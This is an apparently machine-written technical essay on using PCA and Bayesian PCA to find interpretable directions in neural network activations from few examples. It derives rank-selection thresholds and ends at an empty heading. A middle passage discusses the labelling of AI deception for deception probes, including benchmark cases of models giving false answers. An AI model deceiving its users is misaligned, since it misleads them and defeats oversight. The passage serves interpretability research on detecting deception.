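# Unsupervised dimensionality reduction for interpreting neural network activations with few examples

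## Activations, directions and the shortage of labels

Unsupervised dimensionality reduction methods use a small number of directions to describe data with many coordinates, without needing labels. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what a neural network computes between input and output, apply these methods to the network's internal numbers, called activations, and hope that some of the resulting directions match concepts a person would recognise. The best known method is principal component analysis (PCA). Its Bayesian version also estimates from the data how many directions to keep, which seems useful when data is scarce. The usual supervised alternative is to train a small classifier on labelled examples of the concept. Such a classifier easily overfits when it has only a few dozen examples with thousands of activations each, but it is not at all obvious that the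 unsupervised methods do better.

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that one layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word), is called an activation. It is a vector of d numbers, where d is fixed by the architecture. Among the language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), d is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for Pythia-6.9B. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from the much newer Qwen3.5-9B, for which d is also 4,096.

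Reading the d numbers one at a time does not get anyone far. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go through a long run of attempts to interpret single neurons, and the recurring trouble is that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v in the d-dimensional space of activations. Projecting an activation x on it (the dot product v · x) gives one number, which ideally tracks how strongly the concept is present. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, write the assumption behind this as

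x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

Every activation is a weighted sum of fixed unit vectors f, one per concept, and the weights c show which concepts are active.

This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it seems to hold for some concepts and not for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces it to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Even there the result was fragile, since one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Language models appear to store the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. A search for a direction may also fail just because the researcher framed the concept in the wrong way. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white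 with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

### Probe, mean difference, principal component

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations. In its most common form, logistic regression, the predicted probability that x shows the concept is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions fit the labels. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. Training usually also penalizes the squared length of w. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this penalty after rescaling the activations to zero mean and unit variance.

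The mean-difference direction needs no training at all:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference-in-means direction is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. It works well with contrast pairs, which are two versions of one prompt that differ only in the concept, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share.

PCA takes activations without labels. Given m of them, x₁ to xₘ, with mean x̄, the first component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance along v:

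(1/m) Σᵢ (v · (xᵢ − x̄))²

Each further component maximises the same quantity among the directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The rank is the number of components a researcher keeps. Raising the rank doesn't change the components already found. Hänni and colleagues note this convenience for singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation underlying PCA.

All of these procedures return a vector with d entries, but they optimise different things. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for intervening on language models, compares them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows a distinction from neuroimaging: a probe gives the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the mean difference gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The two directions differ when an unrelated property partly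 overlaps with the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case where the directions for truth and another feature are not quite at right angles. The direction found by logistic regression then tilts away from truth to reduce the interference, but the mean difference does not.

The tilt is often small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. For compassion, it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

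PCA uses no labels, so it returns a concept's direction only if the concept is among the largest sources of variation in the activations. A researcher can try to arrange this, for instance by using prompts that differ in little besides the concept.

### What 100 examples can span

If we subtract the mean x̄ from each of n = 100 labelled activation vectors xᵢ with d = 4,096 dimensions, the centred vectors add up to zero. Any one of them therefore equals minus the sum of the other 99, so they span at most 99 dimensions. The examples do not differ in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,997. For any direction v orthogonal to the span, v · (xᵢ − x̄) = 0 for every i.

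No method that uses only these 100 examples can learn anything about such a direction. PCA gives it zero variance. The mean difference is a weighted sum of the centred examples, so it has no component along the direction. A probe with a penalty on squared length also has no component along it, in the coordinates the probe works with, because that component would lengthen w without improving the fit to the training examples. Without the penalty, the component can take any value without changing the fit.

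How much this matters depends on where the concept's true direction lies. If the span were a random 99-dimensional subspace, it would contain on average 99/4,096, or 2.4%, of the squared length of any given direction, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.16. Real examples should do better, because a researcher picks them so that the concept varies, and this variation pulls the span towards the right direction. The span also includes variation from everything else that differs among the 100 texts.

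The ratio γ = d/n is about 41 in this example, and real studies face much the same problem. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which examines how language models encode the size of quantities, used 26 magnitude values with d = 4,096. The regression probe fitted perfectly at every layer (R² = 1.0), so its fit could not help in choosing a layer. As a check, the study ran PCA on the 26 average activations, one per magnitude, and required the first component to correlate with the logarithm of the magnitude above 0.80. PCA receives no information about which magnitude is larger, so a correlation that high is some evidence that the activations encode magnitude, unlike the perfect probe fit. The component is still restricted to the 25 dimensions that 26 averages can span.

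### Why labels run short

Many concepts are easy to label. For example, anyone can list true and false statements about cities. Deception is the standard example of a concept that is hard to label, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve a goal. Labelling an example therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

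Smith and colleagues give examples of how easily answers can be mislabelled as lies. Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but this looks more like a conditioned reflex than an attempt to make Alice believe anything. A benchmark called MASK casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and included stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. They also told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Its false answers about its identity may therefore be sincere mistakes, which should not be labelled as lies.

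Smith and colleagues make this argument about test sets, but it also applies to training labels, which come from the same kinds of scenario. One alternative is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. This works when the model states its intent, but it mislabels every unstated deception as honest.

Labels that researchers can defend for the particular thing they want to detect are scarce, even when data is plentiful. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and the largest training set among them held 129,776 responses. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal deception probe gained 0.032 in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Picking the best probe for each type of deception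 gained 0.108, though this is an upper bound because the probes were chosen with hindsight. If deception really is several things, each needs its own labels, and a dataset of reasonable size has to be split into several small ones.

Labels have another limit, which a larger budget would not remove. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined well enough to label. Unsupervised methods may find concepts that no one anticipated.

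### Few labels, or few activations

"Few examples" can mean few labels or few activations. A researcher may have 100 labelled examples and as many unlabelled activations as she likes, since every token of text she runs through the model yields one. Or she may have only 100 activations in total.

When unlabelled activations are plentiful, an unsupervised method adds information that the labelled examples lack. Once the number of unlabelled activations, m, is well above the dimension, d, the activations can span the whole space, and PCA can estimate how much they vary in each direction. A probe on the 20 leading components then needs labels to fit only 20 weights instead of 4,096.

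However, the unlabelled text has to contain enough examples of the concept. Suppose a share p of the activations shows the concept, which shifts them by a distance δ along its direction. The shift adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. This is 0.25δ² when half the activations show the concept, but about 250 times smaller when one in a thousand does. PCA will then probably rank the direction far below everyday differences of topic and grammar.

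Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the most data of the methods of this kind. They are motivated by the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept rarely active. PCA cannot return more than d directions, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a key reason why the field moved on from it. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the encoder turns an activation x into f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of many more than d directions. Wang and colleagues used 65,536 directions and allowed an average of 128 to be active per input.

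Fitting such a dictionary takes a lot of text. Wang and colleagues trained on one billion tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 SAEs from Google DeepMind, used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, and even the small research SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used five million activations. Someone with few labels can download a trained SAE if one exists for the right model and layer. The training text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good directions for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chats had them.

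The case for unsupervised methods is weaker when both labelled and unlabelled activations are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a researcher who notices a rare behaviour and wants a probe that generalises from a handful of cases. If the researcher has no other activations, ignoring the labels adds no information, and PCA on 100 activations is confined to the same 99 dimensions as the probe. Any advantage of an unsupervised method must then come from fitting fewer weights or from a prior that discards components with little support in the data.

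Researchers cannot always tell which problem they have. A hundred transcripts of 500 tokens each yield 50,000 activations, but tokens from the same transcript resemble each other, and the behaviour occurred in only 100 transcripts.

### Three tests of an interpretable direction

Researchers call a direction "interpretable" when it predicts a concept, when a person can name what it responds to, or when altering it changes the model's behaviour as expected. A direction can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

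Prediction is the easiest to measure. Researchers can project new examples onto the direction and check, for instance with AUC, whether those with the concept score higher. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation when there are so many dimensions, and that even a real correlation does not show that the network uses the information.

To name a direction, a person looks at the inputs with the largest projections onto it and writes down what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues automate this with a language model that reads texts that do and do not activate an SAE direction and proposes an explanation. A model then sorts a shuffled set of texts using only that explanation. The sorting step matters because people are good at finding themes. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study in which annotators gave the same directions in the language model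 BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. They also note that arbitrarily chosen directions often get plausible explanations, too. A name is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents unless random directions have been put through the same procedure for comparison.

Steering tests a direction by intervention. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs and observe the output. The best-known case in the survey by Lee and colleagues is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote about the bridge. Random directions are a useful control here too. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* pushed activations along its magnitude direction at four strengths and compared the effect with that of ten random directions.

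A direction that predicts well may not steer well. Lee and colleagues discuss a theoretical result that links prediction and steering under a suitable choice of inner product, but the proof covers only a network's last layer, whereas probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can drift from one layer or language to another.

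## How Bayesian PCA decides how many directions to keep

PCA on 100 activations gives up to 99 directions with some variance along them, so the user has to choose how many to keep. Bouveyron, Latouche and Mattei (2017), in *Exact Dimensionality Selection for Bayesian PCA*, describe the common practice of plotting the variances from largest to smallest and looking for a bend in the curve. Another practice is to keep enough components to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Sobczyk, Bogdan and Josse (2016), in *Bayesian dimensionality reduction with PCA using penalized semi-integrated likelihood*, warn against this in high dimensions, where the first few components often explain a lot of variance even if the data is entirely random. Bayesian PCA instead uses a probability model of the data to calculate how many directions to keep.

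### PCA as a probability model

Probabilistic PCA assumes that each activation arises as

x = Wz + μ + ε

Here z is a short vector of q independent Gaussian numbers, the latent variables, each with mean zero and variance one. The d × q matrix W, whose entries statisticians call loadings, turns them into an activation. μ is the mean, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. Each column wᵢ of W is a direction multiplied by a length, and the length shows how much the activations vary along that direction beyond the noise. Activations from this model have a Gaussian distribution with covariance

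C = WWᵀ + σ²I

With d = 4,096 and q = 20, the model's covariance has about 82,000 free parameters, compared with about 8.4 million for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood leads straight back to PCA. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, which are the principal components, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be their eigenvalues, which are the variances along them. The best fit is

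wᵢ = √(λᵢ − σ²) uᵢ for i = 1, …, q

σ² = (λ_{q+1} + … + λ_d) / (d − q)

The model keeps the q leading components and takes the average variance along all the others as its noise level.

A researcher cannot choose q by maximizing the likelihood, because a larger q never fits worse. Deng and Craiu (2018) prove this in *Data Distillery* for every q up to the largest possible one. The researcher could instead compare values of q on held-out data, but that requires enough examples to set some aside.

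### A prior that removes components

Bishop, in *Bayesian PCA* (1998), avoids the comparison by starting with the largest possible number of columns, q = d − 1, and letting a prior remove the superfluous ones. The prior on each column is a Gaussian centred on zero:

p(wᵢ | αᵢ) = (αᵢ/2π)^(d/2) exp(−αᵢ‖wᵢ‖²/2)

Each column i has its own precision αᵢ, which controls how strongly the prior pulls that column towards zero. The algorithm estimates all the precisions from the data. This is automatic relevance determination (ARD), which Neal and MacKay introduced earlier for the inputs of neural networks.

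Bishop fits the model with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the latent variables and updating the parameters. Write A for the diagonal matrix of the precisions and M for WᵀW + σ²I. Each round has four steps:

1. For every example xₖ, estimate the latent variables as z̄ₖ = M⁻¹Wᵀ(xₖ − x̄). Their expected products, including the uncertainty that remains, are Eₖ = σ²M⁻¹ + z̄ₖz̄ₖᵀ.
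2. Update the loadings: W = [Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)z̄ₖᵀ] [Σₖ Eₖ + σ²A]⁻¹.
3. Update the noise: σ² = (1/nd) Σₖ {‖xₖ − x̄‖² − 2z̄ₖᵀWᵀ(xₖ − x̄) + Tr(EₖWᵀW)}.
4. Update the precisions: αᵢ = d/‖wᵢ‖².

Step 2 regresses the activations on the estimated latent variables, with σ²A acting as a ridge penalty that has a separate strength for each column. Step 4 then creates a feedback loop in which a shorter column gets a higher precision, which strengthens its penalty in the next round and shortens it further. Unless the data support the column strongly enough to offset the penalty, it shrinks to zero and its precision goes to infinity. Bishop calls the number of remaining columns the effective dimensionality.

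Step 4 uses a shortcut. In the full version, the numerator is the number of entries of wᵢ that the data determines, and computing it requires a large matrix of second derivatives. Bishop replaces this number with d, which assumes that the data determines every entry well. That assumption is reasonable for 300 points in 10 dimensions but much harder to defend for 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

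### How much variance a component needs

Bishop does not say how large an eigenvalue has to be for Bayesian PCA to keep its component, so we derive the threshold below from his update equations.

Hold σ² fixed and consider a column w that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The other columns lie along other eigenvectors, so they don't interfere. Measure everything in units of the noise, with r = λ/σ² and s = ‖w‖²/σ², and let γ = d/n as before. One round of the algorithm leaves the column's direction unchanged and multiplies its length by

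[r/(1 + s)] / [1/(1 + s) + rs/(1 + s)² + γ/s]

The term γ/s comes from the prior. The length stops changing when this fraction equals 1, which we can rearrange to

r = 1 + s + γ(1 + s)²/s

Without the last term this would be r = 1 + s, the maximum-likelihood solution. With it, the right-hand side goes to infinity both as s goes to zero and as s grows. It takes its lowest value, (√γ + √(1 + γ))², at s = √(γ/(1 + γ)). If r is smaller than that, no positive s solves the equation and the column shrinks to nothing. A component can therefore survive only if

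√r ≥ √γ + √(1 + γ)

The table lists the resulting minimum, in units of σ², for a few values of γ, next to the largest eigenvalue that random matrix theory predicts for pure noise. *Automatic PCA Dimension Selection for High Dimensional Data and Small Sample Sizes* (Hoyle, 2008) collects the two results used in the last column. A signal that adds variance Aσ² along one direction produces a sample eigenvalue of about (1 + A)(1 + γ/A)σ², and the signal can be told apart from noise only if A exceeds √γ.

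| γ = d/n | Eigenvalue needed under ARD | Largest eigenvalue of pure noise | Signal needed under ARD, as a multiple of the weakest detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 3.73 | 2.91 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5.83 | 4.00 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 11.9 | 6.66 | 5.1 |
| 41 | 166 | 55 | 19 |

With many examples per dimension, the ARD rule's threshold is just above the noise, as it should be. But with 100 activations of 4,096 dimensions, the rule discards every component with an eigenvalue below 166σ², although eigenvalues above 55σ² are already unlikely to be noise. A concept that is present in half the activations and shifts them by δ adds 0.25δ² to the variance. The rule keeps its component only if δ is at least about 22 noise standard deviations, although a shift of about 5 would be detectable in principle. The shortcut in step 4 probably accounts for some of this strictness, because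 γ enters the condition through the d in that step's formula.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When r is above the minimum, the equation has two solutions for s. A column whose length starts above the lower solution grows or shrinks until it reaches the upper one. A column that starts below the lower solution shrinks to zero, however much variance there is along its direction. The starting values can therefore affect the rank.

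The components that Bayesian PCA keeps are also shorter than in maximum likelihood. At γ = 41, a component that barely survives has s ≈ 1, compared with s ≈ 165 under maximum likelihood. The directions are still the ordinary principal components. ARD determines how many of them to keep and how much weight each one gets, but does not rotate them towards more meaningful directions.

### When the noise estimate collapses

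The derivation held σ² fixed, but the algorithm has to estimate it, and the estimate can be badly wrong with few examples. With 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions, 3,997 of the sample eigenvalues are exactly zero.

Suppose we start, as Bishop suggests, with q = d − 1 columns, and set W and σ² to their maximum-likelihood values. The noise estimate is then the one discarded eigenvalue, which is zero. This makes the penalty σ²A in step 2 zero too, so the prior has no effect. The fitted model keeps all 99 components with nonzero variance and assigns zero variance to the other 3,997 dimensions. Bishop ran into the same singularity when he fitted mixtures of ordinary probabilistic PCA models, and he dropped any mixture component whose σ² went to zero.

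Starting with fewer columns avoids this. Suppose we have 100 activations of pure noise with σ² = 1. The 99 nonzero eigenvalues then lie roughly between 29 and 55, but the mean of all the eigenvalues, including the zeros, is still about 1. Hoyle points out that this mean remains an unbiased estimate of the noise. If we start with the 20 leading components, the leftover variance gives σ² ≈ 0.75. A component then needs an eigenvalue of about 124 to be kept, so Bayesian PCA correctly removes all 20. If we start with 90 components, only the nine smallest nonzero eigenvalues are left to average with the zeros. The estimate of σ² falls to about 0.07 and the required eigenvalue falls to about 12, so all 90 noise components are kept.

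These are rough figures for idealised noise, but they suggest that anyone applying Bayesian PCA to a small set of activations should start with well below n − 1 columns and check whether the answer changes with the starting rank, so the choice of rank is only partly automatic.

### Why an axis need not be a concept

Probabilistic PCA on its own does not even settle which directions are the axes. Take any orthogonal q × q matrix R, such as a rotation, and replace W by WR. Since RRᵀ = I,

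(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ

Multiplying W on the right by a rotation R doesn't change the covariance C or the probability of the data, because a standard Gaussian z has the same distribution after any rotation. Bouveyron and colleagues therefore write the maximum-likelihood solution with an arbitrary R as its last factor. We can learn from the data which subspace the columns of W span and how the variance is distributed within it, but not which set of columns produced that variance.

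The ARD prior breaks most of these ties. Substituting αᵢ = d/‖wᵢ‖² into the prior gives a penalty of (d/2) Σᵢ ln ‖wᵢ‖² plus a constant, which grows with the product of the column lengths. For example, two orthogonal columns with squared lengths 9 and 1 have a squared-length product of 9. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees gives two columns of squared length 5 each, which raises the product to 25 without changing the covariance, so the first version has the lower penalty. By Hadamard's inequality, among all versions of W with the same covariance, those with orthogonal columns have the smallest product, and these columns are the principal axes. If two axes have equal length, rotating them against each other leaves the columns orthogonal, and the tie remains.

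This preference for orthogonal axes comes from the form of the prior, and a network may not store its concepts that way. Suppose two independent concepts have equal variance and their directions f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart. The first principal axis is then proportional to f₁ + f₂ and the second to f₁ − f₂, with variances in the ratio 3 to 1. The first axis blends the two concepts, and the second contrasts them. Bayesian PCA may well keep the correct number of directions, two, even though neither axis matches a concept. The subspace is still useful, because a probe trained on a few labels can look for f₁ inside it.

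### Bishop's experiments

Bishop's first test used 300 points in 10 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven. Bayesian PCA kept three components. The condition above suggests that this was an easy case, because a component needs an eigenvalue of only 1.44 times the noise variance, and the variance in the three signal directions was four times the noise variance.

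In the second test, Bishop used a Gaussian with no clear division between signal and noise. The standard deviations in its 10 directions fell evenly from 1.0 to 0.1. The chosen rank, averaged over 50 runs at each sample size, grew with the number of points. Bishop expects it to reach its maximum of d − 1 with unlimited data, when the Bayesian and maximum-likelihood solutions coincide. So if the variances fall off gradually, the rank that Bayesian PCA returns depends on the number of examples, and we cannot read it as a property of the network.

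The third test comes closest to a shortage of data, with 20 points in 10 dimensions. The standard deviations were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in five directions and 0.04 in the rest. Over 10 runs, Bayesian PCA kept 5.2 components on average. Bishop also fitted ordinary probabilistic PCA with every rank from 1 to 9, and rank 5 gave the highest likelihood on new data. Bayesian PCA came close to that without having to try each rank. The signals were strong here too, since even the weakest had 25 times the variance of the noise, and the condition requires a sample eigenvalue of 3.73 times the noise variance.

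In his one experiment on real data, he fitted a mixture of Bayesian PCA models to 1,500 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels. The six models in the best mixture kept between 54 and 63 of a possible 63 components, so they reduced the dimensionality very little. This mixture's log likelihood on the test images was −293, against −295 for the best mixture of ordinary PCA models.

Bishop concludes that the method can be particularly advantageous for small data sets in high dimensions. But his data sets of 300 points, 20 points and 1,500 digits all had more examples than dimensions, so they do not test that claim.

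### Other ways to choose the rank automatically

*Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA* (Minka, 2000) scores each possible rank by its evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that rank, averaged over all possible values of W, μ and σ². A model with a higher rank can fit more data sets but spreads its probability over all of them, so the evidence penalises unnecessary components. Minka approximates the average with Laplace's method, which replaces the integrand with a Gaussian around its peak. The result depends only on the sample eigenvalues and takes little time to compute.

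The cruder Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is easier to read. For rank q it is

−(n/2) [Σ_{i≤q} ln λᵢ + (d − q) ln σ²] − (p/2) ln n

where p = dq − q(q + 1)/2 + q is the number of free parameters. The first part rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. BIC leaves out every term that does not grow with n. Some of those terms grow with d, so the omission matters when d is large.

Minka compared seven methods, including Bishop's ARD, by counting how often each found the true rank of five in 60 simulated data sets. One experiment had 10 points in 15 dimensions, and another had 60 points in 100 dimensions. BIC did poorly with 10 points, and cross-validation failed because it had too little data to split. Overall, Minka judges his own rule convincingly better than the alternatives. In the 60-point experiment, the weakest signal should give an eigenvalue about 9.9 times the noise. The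 survival condition for ARD requires 8.6 times the noise, so ARD had only a narrow margin.

These two experiments are the most direct evidence on ARD with fewer examples than dimensions. Deng and Craiu left ARD out of their comparison because Minka's had already shown that Laplace methods were better. Sobczyk and colleagues and Bouveyron and colleagues also left it out of their simulations. Minka himself was more cautious, and thought ARD might do better if the test were prediction on new data, because it blends different ranks smoothly instead of picking one.

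#### Corrections for high dimensions

Laplace's method becomes accurate as the number of examples grows while the number of unknowns stays fixed. That condition fails with thousands of dimensions, because each extra component adds thousands of unknowns. Hoyle tested Minka's rule on simulated data with three signals of strength A = 5.5, 4.5 and 3.2. He used 100, 200 or 400 examples and up to 1,000 dimensions, and measured how often the rule chose the correct number of directions over 1,000 data sets. Accuracy fell as he added dimensions, and it fell sooner with fewer examples. In his analysis of the limit of large n (examples) and d (dimensions), Minka's rule misses signals less than about 1.8 times as strong as the weakest detectable one when d/n = 1.1, and less than about twice as strong when d/n = 10.

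Hoyle's correction changes the variables of the integral to the overlaps between each candidate direction and the sample eigenvectors. It also accounts for the very large number of ways a direction can lie outside the span of the data. In the limit, the corrected rule counts the eigenvalues above the noise edge. It stayed accurate up to much higher dimensions than Minka's did in the same simulations.

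At d/n = 2.5, the three signals in this data should produce sample eigenvalues of about 9.4, 8.5 and 7.5 times the noise, all below the ARD minimum of 11.9. Bishop's algorithm would therefore discard all three signals if σ² were set to its true value. According to Hoyle's analysis, even Minka's uncorrected rule would find all three in this setting for large enough n and d. No one seems to have run this comparison, so the result for Bishop's algorithm is inferred from the survival condition alone.

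Sobczyk and colleagues propose a method called PESEL (penalized semi-integrated likelihood). When the data have many more dimensions than examples, it treats the d features as the sample and averages over the loadings instead of the latent variables. Each extra component then adds about n unknowns instead of d (100 instead of 4,096 in the running example), and Laplace's approximation becomes more accurate as d grows.

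The simulations testing PESEL used data with a true rank of five and repeated each setting 100 times. With 50 examples and 2,000 features, PESEL found the correct rank more reliably than any competing method. With 100 examples and 1,600 features, Minka's rule did poorly. Generalised cross-validation, which approximates cross-validation without repeated fitting, beat PESEL when the signal was weak. PESEL was fairly robust when the researchers violated its assumptions by using heavy-tailed noise or by adding pure-noise features equal to half the original number. Minka's rule tended to keep too few components in those tests.

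#### An "exact" marginal likelihood

Bouveyron and colleagues avoid Laplace's approximation by choosing priors that give the density of a single data vector a closed form. They put a Gaussian prior on the entries of W and a gamma prior on σ², and link the two priors by a constraint on their parameters. They then sum the log density over the data set.

Their simulations used 50-dimensional data with a true rank of 20, 40 to 100 examples, and 50 repetitions for each signal strength. Their rule consistently found the right rank more often than Minka's. In a single data set with 100 examples, their rule, Minka's and PESEL all chose rank 20. In another with 40 examples, their rule and PESEL chose rank 19, each with a posterior probability above 99%, and Minka's rule gave 73.8% to rank 18 and 26.2% to rank 19. With 40 examples, all three rules came close but gave the true rank almost no probability.

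I would be careful with the word "exact".

In the model, all activations share one W, but the formula averages over W separately for every data vector, so it depends on the data only through the vectors' lengths. The eigenvalues affect the rule only through the noise estimate that sets the gamma prior and a heuristic that picks the remaining parameter by the shape of the resulting curve. The rule may still work well in practice, but its success in these simulations is stronger evidence for those two choices than for exact integration.

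#### Variational inference and hard thresholds

Variational Bayesian PCA keeps Bishop's ARD prior but treats W as uncertain, and approximates its distribution with a simpler one that factorises. Sobczyk and colleagues report that Bishop recommended this version in a follow-up paper, but object that it doesn't estimate the number of components directly. Bouveyron and colleagues view it more favourably, citing a 2015 analysis by Nakajima and colleagues that gives a condition under which it recovers the true rank perfectly. The disagreement may just be about the word "directly", since a researcher can count the components that the prior hasn't shrunk to near zero.

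Gavish and Donoho's 2014 rule uses no prior and deletes every singular value of the data matrix below a fixed threshold. For a square matrix with known noise, the threshold is 4/√3 times √n σ. This corresponds to an eigenvalue of 5.33σ², which lies between the noise edge of 4σ² and the ARD minimum of 5.83σ² at γ = 1. Bouveyron and colleagues cite the result as showing that such a threshold gives the optimal dimensionality for very large data sets. Deng and Craiu point out that the threshold minimises the error in reconstructing the data, and they don't think it directly gives a rank. Leaving out a real component can improve the reconstruction if that component is noisy enough.

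### What the rules do on real data

The rules look more alike than they are when tested on simulated data, because simulated data has a true rank. Deng and Craiu applied several of them to three sets of gene measurements from cancer samples, each with 168 to 311 times as many features as samples. The first row of the table gives the number of cancer types or subtypes that experts distinguish.

| Rule | Breast cancer (178 samples) | Cancer cell lines (132 samples) | Ovarian cancer (285 samples) |
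|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Deng and Craiu's penalised likelihood | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Bend in the eigenvalue curve | 28 | 27 | 38 |
| Minka | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| PESEL | 43 | 59 | 40 |
| Generalised cross-validation | 74 | 65 | 49 |
| BIC | 154 | 131 | 284 |

For the breast cancer data, the estimates range from 9 to 154 components. In the other two sets, BIC kept one component fewer than the number of samples, so it removed nothing. Deng and Craiu conclude that only their own method gave sensible estimates, but judging estimates by the number of subtypes is questionable, because samples of the same subtype can differ in many real ways and each of these can add a component. The estimates probably vary so much because gene data has no sharp boundary between a few strong directions and equal noise in all the others. Whether activations have such a boundary has to be tested separately.

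When only a few components are kept, they sometimes match a label. Sobczyk and colleagues analysed chemical spectra of urine from 18 mice, with 189 variables per mouse. PESEL kept one component and BIC kept two. The scores on PESEL's component perfectly separated treated from untreated mice, although PCA was run without the group labels. The treatment was evidently the largest source of variation in this experiment.

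Minka's rule chose 120 dimensions for a set of 301 face images, far more than anyone would use to extract features. Minka warns that all these estimators are designed to describe the data's distribution accurately and are not necessarily suitable for finding its salient features. A researcher with a few dozen labels who kept 120 dimensions would have more weights to fit than labels, even if 120 were the statistically correct rank.

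## What theory allows with fewer examples than dimensions, with and without labels

A rule can pick the right number of components even when the components point in the wrong directions. This is a serious risk with 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions, because PCA picks the directions with the most variance, and in a small sample some directions have large variance by chance. Random matrix theory predicts how far the leading component will be from the true direction. A similar calculation for the mean-difference direction, which uses labels, shows how much labels help.

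### One direction hidden in noise

The simplest model for this is the spiked covariance model, which is probabilistic PCA with a single component. The activations have variance 1 in every direction except one, the unit vector v, along which they have variance ℓ = 1 + θ:

C = I + θvvᵀ

All variances are in units of the noise variance. From here on, θ is the signal strength that Hoyle calls A, rather than the mean-difference vector it stood for earlier. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, summarise how PCA behaves in this model when n and d are both large and their ratio γ = d/n is fixed.

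Suppose there is no signal at all. Every direction then has a true variance of 1, but the largest sample eigenvalue comes out at about

(1 + √γ)²

For 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions (γ = 40.96), the noise edge is 54.8, so PCA would return a direction with about 55 times the noise variance even in data that has no special direction.

Now add a signal. Hoyle's limit for telling a signal from noise, θ = √γ, is also the point at which PCA starts to find its direction. Up to that point, the leading component ends up at right angles to v. Beyond it, the squared cosine between the two is

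cos² = (θ² − γ) / (θ² + γθ)

The squared cosine is the share of the component's squared length that lies along v. It is zero at the threshold and rises slowly above it, so a component just past the threshold is nearly useless. In our example the threshold is θ = 6.4, and even at twice that value the squared cosine is only 0.18. Adding examples lowers the threshold slowly, because √(d/n) halves only when n quadruples.

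Specialists call this jump the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (Bhattacharyya, Chattopadhyay and Basu, 2024) reviews how such results extend from Gaussian noise to other distributions, a property called universality. The results do depend on the noise being equal in every direction, which researchers have to check on real activations.

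#### Could a better method do it?

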